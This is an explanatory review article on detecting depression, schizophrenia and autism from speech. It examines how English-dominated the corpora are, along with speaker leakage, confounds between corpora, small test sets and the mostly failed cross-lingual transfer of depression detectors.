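# Speech-based mental health detection across languages, dialects and cultures

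## How does software detect mental illness from speech, and how English are its data?

Speech-based mental health detection uses software to estimate, from a recording of a person talking, whether that person has a condition such as depression, schizophrenia or autism, or how severe the condition is. The model that makes the estimate is called a detector. Researchers train it on a corpus, a collection of recordings with diagnostic labels. Most corpora were recorded at one site, in one language, with one speaking task. Depression is by far the most studied condition.

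A detector that works on speakers of one language may fail on speakers of another. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026) trained depression detectors on interviews with 75 English speakers and then ran them, unchanged, on ten Mandarin speakers, five depressed and five not. Two of the detectors, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, classified all ten as not depressed. On English speakers held out of the training data, the same two methods had scored a clip of a depressed person above a clip of a non-depressed one nearly 80% of the time.

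A clinic could not have told from that output that the tool was failing to pick out the people a clinician should see, because a tool that clears everybody looks much like one that works well on healthy people. Detectors have also been tested outside the laboratory. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, evaluated one inside a large American organisation that both insures and treats patients.

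The Mandarin result comes from only ten speakers, though, five of them depressed. A detector that catches two in five depressed Mandarin speakers on average would still miss all five about one time in thirteen. Language is also only one possible reason for the failure. The Mandarin recordings came from a different kind of interview with a different group of people, and when Pattanayak and colleagues trained the same two methods on Mandarin alone, the methods did little better than chance on the same ten speakers.

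### From voice to score

Clinicians have long judged patients partly by how they talk. People with depression tend to speak more slowly, pause for longer and vary their pitch less, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* (Cummins, Dineley and colleagues, 2023), a British, Spanish and Dutch study that enrolled 585 people with a history of depression, found that those with worse symptoms spoke more slowly and more quietly. Some patients with schizophrenia say very little (alogia) or speak in a flat voice (blunted affect), while others talk fast and without stopping (pressured speech) or slide from one topic to the next. *Can Natural Speech Prosody Distinguish Autism Spectrum Disorders?* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies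 and found that autistic speakers have, on average, a higher pitch and a wider pitch range than non-autistic speakers, but that differences in timing were unreliable.

A marker is a measurable feature that differs on average between people with and without a condition. Single markers are weak, so detectors combine many of them. The largest difference Ma and colleagues report between autistic and non-autistic people is 0.67 standard deviations, for pitch range. If pitch range follows a bell curve in both groups, the autistic person has the wider range in only about 68 of 100 random pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic person.

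Researchers first have to record people talking, and in depression research they usually ask them to read aloud or speak spontaneously, as *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) notes. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies of depression detection, of which 76 used free speech, 38 used reading and three had people count. Some schizophrenia studies also ask people to describe a picture or retell something they have just heard. Cummins and colleagues had participants do both of the usual tasks by smartphone every two weeks, reading part of Aesop's fable of the north wind and the sun and then talking about something they were looking forward to. When everyone reads the same words, any difference between speakers must lie in the voice. In free speech, people also differ in the words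 they choose, and the interviewer's questions affect what they say.

The acoustic approach analyzes the sound of speech and ignores its meaning. It relies mostly on prosody, which covers pitch, loudness, rhythm and pausing. Software measures the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. It also measures loudness, speaking rate, the length of pauses, and the resonances of the vocal tract, which shift as the jaw, tongue and lips move.

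For years each research group chose its own measurements, which made results hard to compare. The extended Geneva Acoustic Minimalistic Parameter Set, or eGeMAPS, is a standard list of 88 numbers per speaker. Most describe frequency and how energy spreads between low and high tones, while 14 describe loudness and only six describe timing. In *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, de Boer, Voppel and colleagues (2023) applied this method with particular care. They interviewed 142 Dutch patients and 142 matched controls on neutral topics, placing a microphone two centimetres from each person's mouth because distance alters recorded loudness. They removed the interviewer's speech, computed the 88 numbers, and trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. The ten most useful measurements included short, broken stretches of voicing and longer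 silences.

A newer form of the acoustic route replaces the chosen measurements with a speech encoder, a large model pretrained on unlabelled speech. HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 are the common ones. During pretraining the developers hide parts of the audio and train the model to predict the hidden parts from the rest. The trained model then turns any clip into a list of numbers, an embedding, and researchers train a small classifier on top. Pattanayak and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping three-second clips and gave every clip its speaker's label. They passed the clips through WavLM and averaged the output of one of its middle layers over time, which left 768 numbers per clip. Their logistic regression learns one weight for each number:

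p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the embedding, w the weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the clip comes from a depressed speaker. If the detector classifies at least half of a person's clips as depressed, it flags the person.

Many voice detectors still rely on older, hand-chosen features rather than pretrained encoders. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, reviewed 37 evaluations of voice detectors. Of these, 21 used only hand-chosen features, eight used only pretrained embeddings, and six used both.

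Word-based detection starts with a transcript, typed by a person or produced by speech recognition software. Researchers can turn the text into numbers by counting individual words, by using a dictionary to count words in psychological categories such as sadness, or by running it through a pretrained language model such as BERT. They can also give the transcript to a chatbot-style model and ask for a judgement. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, reviewed 129 results from word-based detection. The largest group, 48, used features from models like BERT and GPT.

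The two routes overlap. Whisper, a speech recognition model, encodes audio too, but its developers trained it to produce transcripts. *Probing Mental Health Information in Speech Foundation Models* (2024) compared it with HuBERT on recordings of 860 French speakers, labelled using a depression questionnaire. When people described their mood and sleep, the medium-sized version of Whisper scored 0.60 on the F1 measure (explained below), level with HuBERT. When they only counted from one to twenty, Whisper's score fell to 0.29 and HuBERT's to near 0.5. Whisper's score seems to have depended largely on what people said.

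### What the labels measure

A detector learns to reproduce its labels, whatever they measure. The most common label for depression is a questionnaire score. The PHQ-8 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has eight questions that people answer about their own symptoms, and the PHQ-9 adds one on suicidal thoughts. Researchers usually count people who score 10 or more as depressed. Of the 105 studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, 51 used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, and 23 used the Beck Depression Inventory, another self-report questionnaire. Only ten used the criteria of the DSM, the American diagnostic manual.

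Muntean-Codrea and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. They threw out every evaluation that rested on self-report alone, because the questionnaires serve to screen people and track symptoms, and a high score is not a diagnosis. Mixed labels also complicate comparisons between languages. In *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression*, Le, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) used Vietnamese speakers who rated themselves and Japanese speakers whom clinicians had rated, so any difference between the two groups could come from language, the rating method or both. A separate problem is that even the same questionnaire may not measure the same thing in two cultures.

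For schizophrenia, the label is either a psychiatrist's diagnosis or a score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. Positive symptoms are additions, such as delusions and hallucinations, and negative symptoms are losses, such as flat emotion and withdrawal. De Boer and colleagues note that raters often disagree on some of the items. For autism, the usual reference is the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a clinician scores a person's behaviour during a standardised session. *Atypical connectivity aids conversation in autism* reports a speech classifier that was right for 74% of participants. The two autistic people it missed had the lowest ADOS score that still allows a diagnosis, which suggests that at least some errors occur in borderline cases.

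### Reading the scores

A detector can miss people who are ill or flag people who are well. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people with the condition whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The first column of figures below converts the Dutch schizophrenia result of de Boer and colleagues into whole numbers of people. The second applies the same sensitivity and specificity to an imaginary 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill.

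| | Study: 142 ill, 142 well | Imagined: 100 ill, 900 well |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 121 | 85 |
| Ill and missed | 21 | 15 |
| Well and flagged | 18 | 115 |
| Well and cleared | 124 | 785 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The detector is the same in both columns. Precision halves because there are many more well people to flag by mistake, which lowers F1. F1 scores from corpora with different shares of patients are not directly comparable, and this matters a good deal when the corpora are in different languages.

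A useless detector can also get a high F1 score. If half the test speakers are depressed, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.67. In the English-to-Mandarin test of Pattanayak and colleagues, the highest F1, 0.71, went to a network that flagged all five depressed speakers and four of the five healthy ones. Accuracy, by contrast, can be high for a detector that misses most depressed speakers, if most of the test speakers are healthy. Liu and colleagues list a 2019 network by Chlasta and colleagues with an accuracy of 78% that caught only 14% of the depressed speakers. Its accuracy was high because it correctly cleared all the healthy speakers, who were the majority.

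The AUC is the probability that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it, so it does not depend on a cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. De Boer and colleagues reached 0.92. But software with a good AUC can still make poor decisions if its cut-off is wrong for a new group of speakers. One of Pattanayak and colleagues' networks, trained on English and Mandarin together, had an AUC of 0.80 on the Mandarin test but flagged only one in five depressed speakers.

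Maran and colleagues took the best and worst figures from each study and pooled the two sets separately. The best figures average 0.84 for sensitivity and 0.83 for specificity, and the worst average 0.63 and 0.60. Most of these figures come from testing a detector on the same corpus it was trained on.

### The corpora and their languages

A handful of depression corpora turn up again and again.

| Corpus | Language | People | Speech | Label |
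|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 189 | Interview by an on-screen virtual interviewer | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC (extends DAIC-WOZ) | English | 275 | Same | PHQ-8 |
| AViD (2014 release) | German | 84 | Reading and free answers | Beck Depression Inventory |
| MODMA | Mandarin | 52 | Interview and reading | Clinical diagnosis, PHQ-9 |
| CMDC | Mandarin | 78 | Clinical interview | Structured diagnostic interview |
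| EATD | Mandarin | 162 | Interview | Self-rating Depression Scale |
| Androids | Italian | 118 | Reading and interview | Psychiatrists' diagnosis |

All of these corpora are small. DAIC-WOZ, the most used, has 56 people above the PHQ-8 cut-off. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) counts 1,503 recordings in MODMA, but they come from 52 people, 23 of them depressed. CMDC has 26 depressed speakers and EATD has 30, so the three Mandarin corpora together include 79. EATD was the first public depression corpus in Chinese, according to *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (2026). Androids is better balanced, with 64 patients, and contains about nine hours of speech, mostly interviews, according to *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026).

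Other languages have data too, though outside researchers cannot always access them. Liu and colleagues list a Hungarian database of 182 people and a Thai one of 93. The largest clinician-labelled collection in the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues is CONVERGE, a Chinese dataset with 7,959 participants. English also has very large collections, such as an app-based set from about 11,000 people that Fisher and colleagues describe. The Spanish corpora in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* cover Parkinson's disease and cognitive decline, not psychiatric illness. The clearest Spanish depression sample is the 143 people in the Spanish arm of the smartphone study by Cummins and colleagues.

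How English the field is as a whole depends on what one counts, and two more reviews cover different material. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) catalogued datasets of free text, including clinical notes, essays and interview transcripts. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026) searched for earlier attempts to predict schizophrenia symptoms from speech.

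| What the review counts | English | Chinese | Other or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based depression results (Fisher and colleagues) | 93 of 129 | 14 | 22 |
| The same, leaving out DAIC corpora | 20 of 56 | 14 | 22 |
| Deep-learning depression studies on speech (Liu and colleagues) | 17 of 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Distinct corpora behind those studies | 2 of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Clinician-labelled voice evaluations (Muntean-Codrea and colleagues) | None listed, of 37 | 23 | 14 |
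| Free-text mental health datasets (Puspo and colleagues) | 28 of 45 | 8 | 9 |
| Schizophrenia symptom studies (He and colleagues) | 9 of 14 | 3 | 2 |

For depression, much of the English majority comes from one family of interviews, the DAIC corpora. DAIC-WOZ is used in 16 of the 25 studies in Liu and colleagues and 35 of the 105 in Maran and colleagues. Without the DAIC corpora, the English share of the word-based results falls from 72% to 36%. Researchers reuse DAIC because it is easy to obtain and comes with published scores to beat. Guides for newcomers reinforce this habit. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) singles out three public datasets, of which two are English (DAIC-WOZ and a set of Reddit posts) and the third is MODMA.

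Most speech data labelled with a clinician's diagnosis are not in English. Chinese accounts for 23 of the 37 evaluations in the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, followed by Italian with four and Korean and Japanese with two each. English is missing mainly because the review excluded data with self-report labels, including DAIC-WOZ. That rule is debatable, but applying it shows that the best-labelled depression speech is not in English. The only two collections in the review with more than 1,000 people are both Chinese.

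Schizophrenia research is also moving beyond English. The earlier symptom studies are mostly English, and 11 of the 14 had fewer than 50 patients. A later corpus assembled by He and colleagues has 453 patients from ten countries, only 42 of them English speakers. *Automatic language analysis identifies and predicts schizophrenia in first-episode of psychosis* lists language-analysis work in Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Autism research has non-English sites too, including the child psychiatry unit in Tours, France, where Briend, David and colleagues tested a voice classifier (*Voice acoustics allow classifying autism spectrum disorder with high accuracy*, 2023).

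Fisher, Maran and Muntean-Codrea and their colleagues all searched only for publications in English, so these counts will have missed work that appeared only in Chinese, Spanish or Japanese. The non-English work is mostly in Mandarin. Maran and colleagues list the country of each of their 105 studies. China has the most, with 33, India has 12 and Hungary ten, and no African country appears. These figures overstate the spread of languages, since a team in China or India may well have trained on the English DAIC-WOZ data.

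### The other places where English gets in

A detector's encoder brings in far more English than its labelled corpora do. WavLM's developers pretrained it on 94,000 hours of English speech, about ten thousand times the length of the Androids corpus. The original versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learned from English audiobooks. So a detector trained and tested only on Mandarin-speaking patients may still represent their voices with features learned from English, which may be one reason for poor transfer. Some encoders are multilingual, such as the version of HuBERT that He and colleagues used for their ten-country corpus.

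Speech recognition makes more mistakes on under-represented languages and accents, and on noisy clinical recordings, as He and colleagues note in explaining why they worked without transcripts. These mistakes carry over into the text features. A detector could then be responding to how accurately the software transcribed someone's speech, which depends only partly on the person's mental state.

Tools that analyze the text with a psychological dictionary need one in the patient's language. One Turkish study in the review by Fisher and colleagues used a Turkish version of an older Harvard dictionary. Another study translated Chinese interviews into English so that it could pool them with DAIC. Translation keeps the gist but discards the patient's own grammar and choice of words. Less training text is also available in languages other than English. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026),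 which tested language models on social media posts in several languages, describes non-English collections as mostly small, with 1,100 posts for Bengali, though a Russian set has 32,018. For psychosis, *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 automatic language measures on German and Russian speakers, a comparison across languages that few studies had made systematically.

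Detectors don't have to depend on English. The Dutch schizophrenia detector of de Boer and colleagues contains no English. It computes the 88 eGeMAPS measurements with the same formulas for any recording, and its random forest was trained only on Dutch speakers, so it has learned nothing about anyone else.

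## What counts as a failure to generalise, and what distorts the measurement?

Researchers use "cross-lingual" for at least four kinds of experiment, which differ in how much the detector has learned from the test language. The same score can therefore mean quite different things.

| Experiment | What the detector learns from | What a good score in the new language shows |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Labelled speech in the new language only | The design can learn the condition in that language |
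| Mixed-language training | Labelled speech in both languages | The detector works in the new language, perhaps only because of the data from that language |
| Adaptation | Labelled speech in one language, then a little data from the new one | The old data help, provided that a detector trained on the new data alone does worse |
| Zero-shot transfer | Labelled speech in the other language only | At least some signs of the condition carry over |

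Zero-shot transfer is the hardest test and the easiest to invalidate. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, used their target corpora only for the final scoring and kept the cut-off from the original corpus. If they had used labelled speakers from the target corpus to pick a new cut-off, they would have been adapting the detector. Papers do not always make this distinction. Pattanayak and colleagues describe their alignment method as needing no fine-tuning on the target language, but it takes effect only in mixed-language training, which includes labelled clips from 31 Mandarin speakers.

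A detector fails to generalise if it does clearly worse on speakers of a new language than a detector trained in that language does on the same people. Comparing its scores in the new and original languages is simpler, but the two sets of speakers may not be equally easy to classify.

### An Italian design retrained on Mandarin

*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* presents retraining as generalisation. It applies CDMA (Cross-Data Multilevel Attention), a network that had done well on Italian speech, to the 52 Mandarin speakers of MODMA. Each speaker had read a fable aloud and answered 18 interview questions, six each on positive, neutral and negative themes. Software turned the audio into 32 acoustic measurements every hundredth of a second. The network looks for patterns within the reading and within the answers, then gives extra weight to passages of each that resemble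 the speaker's average in the other.

The researchers split the speakers into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. They repeated this 50 times with different random starting weights. The mean F1 was 82.1% when they combined the reading with neutral answers, 84.4% with positive answers and 85.0% with negative ones. The best single run reached 89.6%.

This is decent evidence that the design is not tied to Italian, since the same 32 measurements and architecture can separate depressed from healthy speakers in a tonal language, with only 23 depressed people to learn from. But the Mandarin detector was trained without Italian recordings or weights learned from Italian. The Italian version could rely on slow speech and the Mandarin version on low energy, and both would still score well. The paper distinguishes its approach from transfer learning, yet concludes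 that the patterns it found "may be largely language-independent". Supporting that conclusion would require testing the Italian-trained network on Mandarin speakers, or showing that the two networks respond to the same features.

The 89.6% figure also needs care because it comes from the researchers' best run. They compare it with the published scores of other methods, the strongest of which reached 85.6%. The mean for their own configuration was 84.4%, slightly lower than that. Luck in the random set-up can matter a great deal with so few speakers. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues ran one simple depression classifier 50 times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76.

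### Speaker leakage

CDMA kept each person's recordings together when it divided the data, but many studies do not. Depression corpora have few people but hours of audio, so researchers cut the recordings into clips and give each clip its speaker's label. If they then split the clips at random, the same person's clips end up in both the training and test data. A model can learn to associate a particular voice with the label "depressed" and repeat that label when the voice appears in the test data. If the clips overlap, as those of Pattanayak and colleagues do by half, some of the test audio is also in the training data.

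Pattanayak and colleagues measured the effect of speaker overlap by running the same logistic regression on the same WavLM embeddings twice, once with no speaker in both the training and test sets and once with clips split at random.

| Corpus | Speakers kept apart: F1 | AUC | Clips split at random: F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC (English) | 0.481 | 0.643 | 0.747 | 0.888 |
| MODMA (Mandarin) | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.856 | 0.933 |

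Nearly all the inflation came from the shared speakers. Computing feature scaling from the training and test data together was also a mistake, but it changed F1 by less than 0.001.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, ran a more tightly controlled version on DAIC-WOZ. They set aside 38 of the 189 speakers and tested every model on the same 714 segments from those 38. Every training set had 5,117 segments, either all from the other 151 people or with 714 from the test speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model classified 97.65% of test segments correctly when its training set included the test speakers and 58.74% when it did not. Labelling everyone as not depressed would be correct for 70% of the people in DAIC-WOZ. When the training set included the test speakers, the model's internal features also identified the speaker correctly for 91% of segments,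 against 2.6% by chance. Training the model to discard speaker identity raised accuracy on new speakers only to 62%.

Leakage can make the drop in performance between languages look larger than it is. An English corpus and a Mandarin corpus have no speakers in common, so zero-shot scores are free of leakage, but the within-language scores they are compared with may not be. A zero-shot F1 of 0.45 on MODMA would look like a very large loss next to 0.856 but a moderate one next to 0.628. This literature already contains leaked scores. Pattanayak and colleagues checked the public code of an earlier English and Mandarin study, a master's thesis with a Mandarin F1 near 0.95, and found that it splits segments at random.

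It is hard to say how common leakage is, because many papers leave out the details. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, audited papers that estimate PHQ-8 scores on DAIC-WOZ. Of the 66 that reached their quality check, 61 omitted something a reader would need to repeat the work, such as the data split or training procedure. At least six had speaker leakage, and 16 more described their processing too vaguely to tell. Only 20 reported a score on a held-out test set, and 54 relied on a single run. Sha and colleagues found leakage, or a high risk of it, in 12 of 25 depression studies, and only one of the 25 used more than one random seed. The count of 12 may be too high, since the only evidence for two of them is that the training and validation curves match suspiciously well.

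Danylenko and Unold also trained their own audio model with and without leakage. They scored it with R², the share of the variation in PHQ-8 scores that a model explains, which is negative when a model does worse than guessing the average for everyone. Leakage raised R² from −0.25 to 0.26 on the validation data, but lowered it from −0.06 to −0.25 on people who were not in the training data. So leakage made the detector look useful while making it worse, probably because training kept rewarding it for memorising voices.

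The audit also found that 28 of the 66 papers gave the model the interviewer's turns, which can be another shortcut. Earlier work on DAIC-WOZ had shown that a text model given only the interviewer's prompts can match or beat one given the participant's answers. Splitting the data by speaker does not remove this shortcut. A model that relies on the questions in an English interview will also fail on a Mandarin interview with different questions, however similar the patients are.

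### Differences between corpora

When researchers test a model on another language, they nearly always use another corpus, with a different microphone, room, task, age range and mix of severity. Pattanayak and colleagues list age, recording conditions and interview structure as things other than language that may have affected their English-to-Mandarin results. Sometimes the patients' other illnesses also differ. Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, studied transfer from English speakers in the general population to German speakers with multiple sclerosis. Their models averaged 66% across sensitivity and specificity, where 50% is chance. Multiple sclerosis can itself affect speech, so this result does not show that the change to German caused the errors.

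Such differences can mislead a detector within a single language too. For a 2013 competition at the Interspeech speech conference, the organisers released recordings of French-speaking children imitating sentences. Some had autism or a related developmental disorder, some had a language impairment, and the rest were developing typically. The organisers' baseline separated the typical children from the others with 92.8% average recall. But researchers had recorded the typical children in school classrooms and the others in two clinics. Bone, Chaspari and colleagues (2013), in *Classifying Language-Related Developmental Disorders from Speech Cues*, noticed a distinct echo in the classroom recordings and asked how well a classifier could do without using the speech at all.

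A very simple model reached 79.7% on the two-way task using the average energy below 400 Hz, a range in which the recordings also showed what may have been electrical hum. On the task of telling all four diagnostic groups apart, where chance is 25%, it got 51.4%, about the same as the organisers' baseline, which used 6,373 features. Using only the stretches that software marked as silence still gave 41%. Pitch and duration patterns, which a room should affect less, gave about 70% on the two-way task.

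Bone and colleagues could not measure the echo directly, and they say other processing steps may have contributed to the result on silence. Still, it is hard to see what else in silence could predict a diagnosis. A detector trained on these recordings would probably do badly on autistic children in Denmark or Japan, and just as badly in a different French school.

Ishikawa and Duke tested a published Chinese depression detector that works from interview transcripts. Its F1 was about 0.95 on CMDC, the corpus it came from. They applied it unchanged to two other Chinese corpora, MODMA and PDCH (recorded consultations with clinicians' severity ratings), and then to English and Italian corpora.

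| Test corpus | Language | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC, its own corpus | Mandarin | 78 | 0.98 |
| MODMA | Mandarin | 36 | 0.67 |
| PDCH, at three severity cut-offs | Chinese | 62 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.58 |
| Androids | Italian | 116 | 0.47 |

The model's failure in English and Italian is unsurprising, since its underlying language model learned from Chinese text. Its failure on other Chinese corpora is more informative, because most of the fall from 0.98 to 0.58 on E-DAIC also appears there, without any change of language. Testing only on E-DAIC would have made the fall look like a language effect.

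The cut-off also failed, as the same one seems to have classified everyone in E-DAIC as depressed and everyone in PDCH as healthy. Ishikawa and Duke report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for depressed and healthy people. On E-DAIC it was 0.238, the score that results from flagging all 275 people as depressed. The three PDCH scores, 0.127, 0.361 and 0.446, are consistent with classifying all 62 people as healthy.

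Text detectors generalise poorly partly because their scores depend on what people talk about. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to pick out the parts of E-DAIC interviews that were dense with symptoms and the parts that were not. Text detectors gave the same person a probability of depression 0.42 higher, on average, on the symptom-dense parts. For audio detectors the difference was −0.004. An interview that asks more about sleep and mood will therefore raise a text detector's scores even if the patients are no more depressed, and interviews usually differ between languages.

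### Designs that would isolate language

To measure the effect of language alone, researchers would have to hold everything else constant, for example by running one protocol at several sites in different languages, with the same microphones, speaking tasks and diagnostic interview. They would need at least two sites per language, because the difference between two Spanish sites, for instance, shows how much a change of site alone lowers accuracy. The smartphone study by Cummins and colleagues comes fairly close, as its participants did the same two tasks in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands. But it compared markers rather than detectors, and it covered each language in only one country.

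Bilingual speakers allow a cleaner comparison, because recording the same person in both languages in one session keeps the voice, room, microphone and severity of illness the same. At least one such corpus exists. *Language-Agnostic Analysis of Speech Depression Detection* (2024) collected depression-labelled recordings from 132 Malayalam-speaking bilinguals and reports promising detection in both English and Malayalam with a neural network.

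Good scores in both languages do not isolate the effect of language, though. The most informative test with such recordings would train a model on some speakers' English, then test it on other speakers' English and Malayalam. If the same speakers appeared in both sets, the leakage problem would return in a new form, because the model could recognise in Malayalam a voice it had learned in English. People also tend to speak a second language more slowly and with more pauses, which is how depressed people speak too. A bilingual study therefore has to compare depressed and healthy speakers within each language, and ideally include people whose first language is English as well as people whose first language is Malayalam.

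### What ten speakers can show

Even with a perfect design, a small test set gives unreliable numbers. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of depressed people the detector flags, FP the number of healthy people it flags and FN the number of depressed people it misses. Pattanayak and colleagues' Mandarin test set has five depressed and five healthy speakers, so a detector that flags everybody has TP = 5, FP = 5 and FN = 0, which gives an F1 of 10/15, or 0.667. If it clears one healthy speaker, its F1 rises to 10/14, or 0.714. A network with that result had the highest F1 in their English-to-Mandarin test. After mixed-language training with the larger version of WavLM, a network that flagged all ten people had the highest F1 of the five methods, and the other four scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Pattanayak and colleagues mark these results as degenerate, but a reader who compared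 only F1 scores would choose a detector that can't tell depressed speakers from healthy ones.

Sensitivity is no more stable. If a detector finds four of the five depressed speakers, the 95% interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 28% to 99%. A detector that catches only 28% of depressed people would still find at least four out of five about one time in forty. If a detector finds one of the five, the interval runs from under 1% to 72%, so the two intervals overlap from about 28% to 72%. Pattanayak and colleagues call these counts descriptive and base their main Mandarin claims on a larger test that holds out each of the 52 speakers in turn.

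They also give much tighter confidence intervals, such as 0.46 to 0.51 for one network's F1 on the Mandarin test set. An interval that narrow almost certainly comes from resampling the ten speakers' 2,394 clips as if each clip were a new person, rather than resampling the speakers. It describes how the score would vary with other clips from the same ten speakers, but a clinic needs to know how it would vary with new speakers.

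Larger test sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. The official E-DAIC test set has 56 people. Ishikawa and Duke ranked 96 detector configurations on it and compared the ranking with cross-validation on the other 219 participants. The configuration that came first on the test set came 41st in cross-validation, and it stayed first in only 32% of resamples of the test participants. Researchers need roughly 60 depressed speakers to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points either way, and MODMA, CMDC and EATD each have 30 or fewer.

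### What to compare a drop with

The logistic regression of Pattanayak and colleagues, trained on English, had an F1 of 0.64 on English and 0.21 on Mandarin, a fall of 0.43. The same method trained on Mandarin scored only 0.46 on the same ten Mandarin speakers, so about 0.18 of the fall has nothing to do with crossing from English. Even that split is rough, because the two test sets have different shares of depressed people. Flagging everyone as depressed would score 0.41 on the English test speakers and 0.67 on the Mandarin ones. AUC doesn't depend on the share of depressed people, and when the training and test languages matched, it was 0.79 in English and 0.54 in Mandarin. Since even a Mandarin-trained detector barely beats chance on the Mandarin test, that test is little use for measuring what an English-trained detector loses.

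The Mandarin baseline is uncertain. On MODMA, logistic regression on WavLM embeddings has an F1 of 0.46 on the ten test speakers, 0.63 in the leakage experiment and 0.71 when Pattanayak and colleagues hold out each speaker in turn and score whole speakers. CDMA averages 0.82 to 0.85 on the same corpus. All of these results come from testing on speakers who were not in the training data. The same zero-shot result can look like a small drop or a large one depending on which baseline a researcher chooses, so the comparison has to use the same method, the same test speakers and the same way of scoring.

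English baselines deserve the same suspicion. Ishikawa and Duke held out each E-DAIC participant in turn and reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 with a model that reads transcripts, while some papers report 90% or more on these interviews. Sha and colleagues took 11 acoustic measures that had looked promising in earlier work and tested them on an American dataset of several hundred people recorded in varied real-world settings. Their logistic regression caught 49% of the people with depression and wrongly flagged 41% of those without it. Their models were fairly simple, and a modern speech encoder might do better. But a detector that weak could show no drop in another language because its accuracy was already close to chance.

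## Does a depression detector trained in one language work in another?

A depression detector trained in one language usually does not work in another. In most published zero-shot tests, it does about as well as guessing or gives nearly everyone the same answer. In a few tests, detectors did clearly better than chance, and the best result came from one trained on Italian and tested on Mandarin. The studies are small, and in nearly all of them the training and test data differ in much more than language, so they are better evidence of how often transfer fails than of why.

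### Early tests in European languages

Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German recordings from the 2014 AVEC competition, a contest in estimating depression and emotion from audio and video. They tested the models on conversations in another language between clinicians and patients hospitalized for suicide risk. The hospital recorded each patient at admission and again at release. Some of the models gave scores that correlated with clinicians' ratings of the patients on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, and with whether the recording came from admission or release.

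That is evidence of transfer, but from a lenient test. When researchers try many models, a few will correlate with the ratings by luck. A model can also rank patients roughly correctly while scoring all of them far too high or too low. This may be why Pattanayak and colleagues cite the same study as showing that prediction "degrades sharply" between corpora.

In *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues (2016) compared speech recordings from three countries. The Australian corpus had 30 severely depressed people and 30 healthy people answering open questions. The American corpus had 19 severely depressed people and 19 with few symptoms, recorded in clinical interviews. The German corpus had 16 of each, telling stories to a computer. The researchers computed 504 summary measures of pitch, loudness, voice quality and resonance from each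 person's speech. They kept the measures that differed significantly between the two groups in the training data (64 on average) and used them to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier. When training and test speakers came from the same corpora, they tested the classifier on one person at a time after training it on the others.

The reported scores are averages of sensitivity and specificity. Because the two groups in each corpus are the same size, each average equals the share of people classified correctly.

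| Trained on | Tested on | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| American | American | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| German | German | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| All three | All three | 97 of 130 (75%) |
| Australian | American and German | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| American | Australian and German | 48 of 92 (52%) |
| German | Australian and American | 39 of 98 (40%) |
| Australian and German | American | 21 of 38 (55%) |
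| American and German | Australian | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Australian and American | German | 16 of 32 (50%) |

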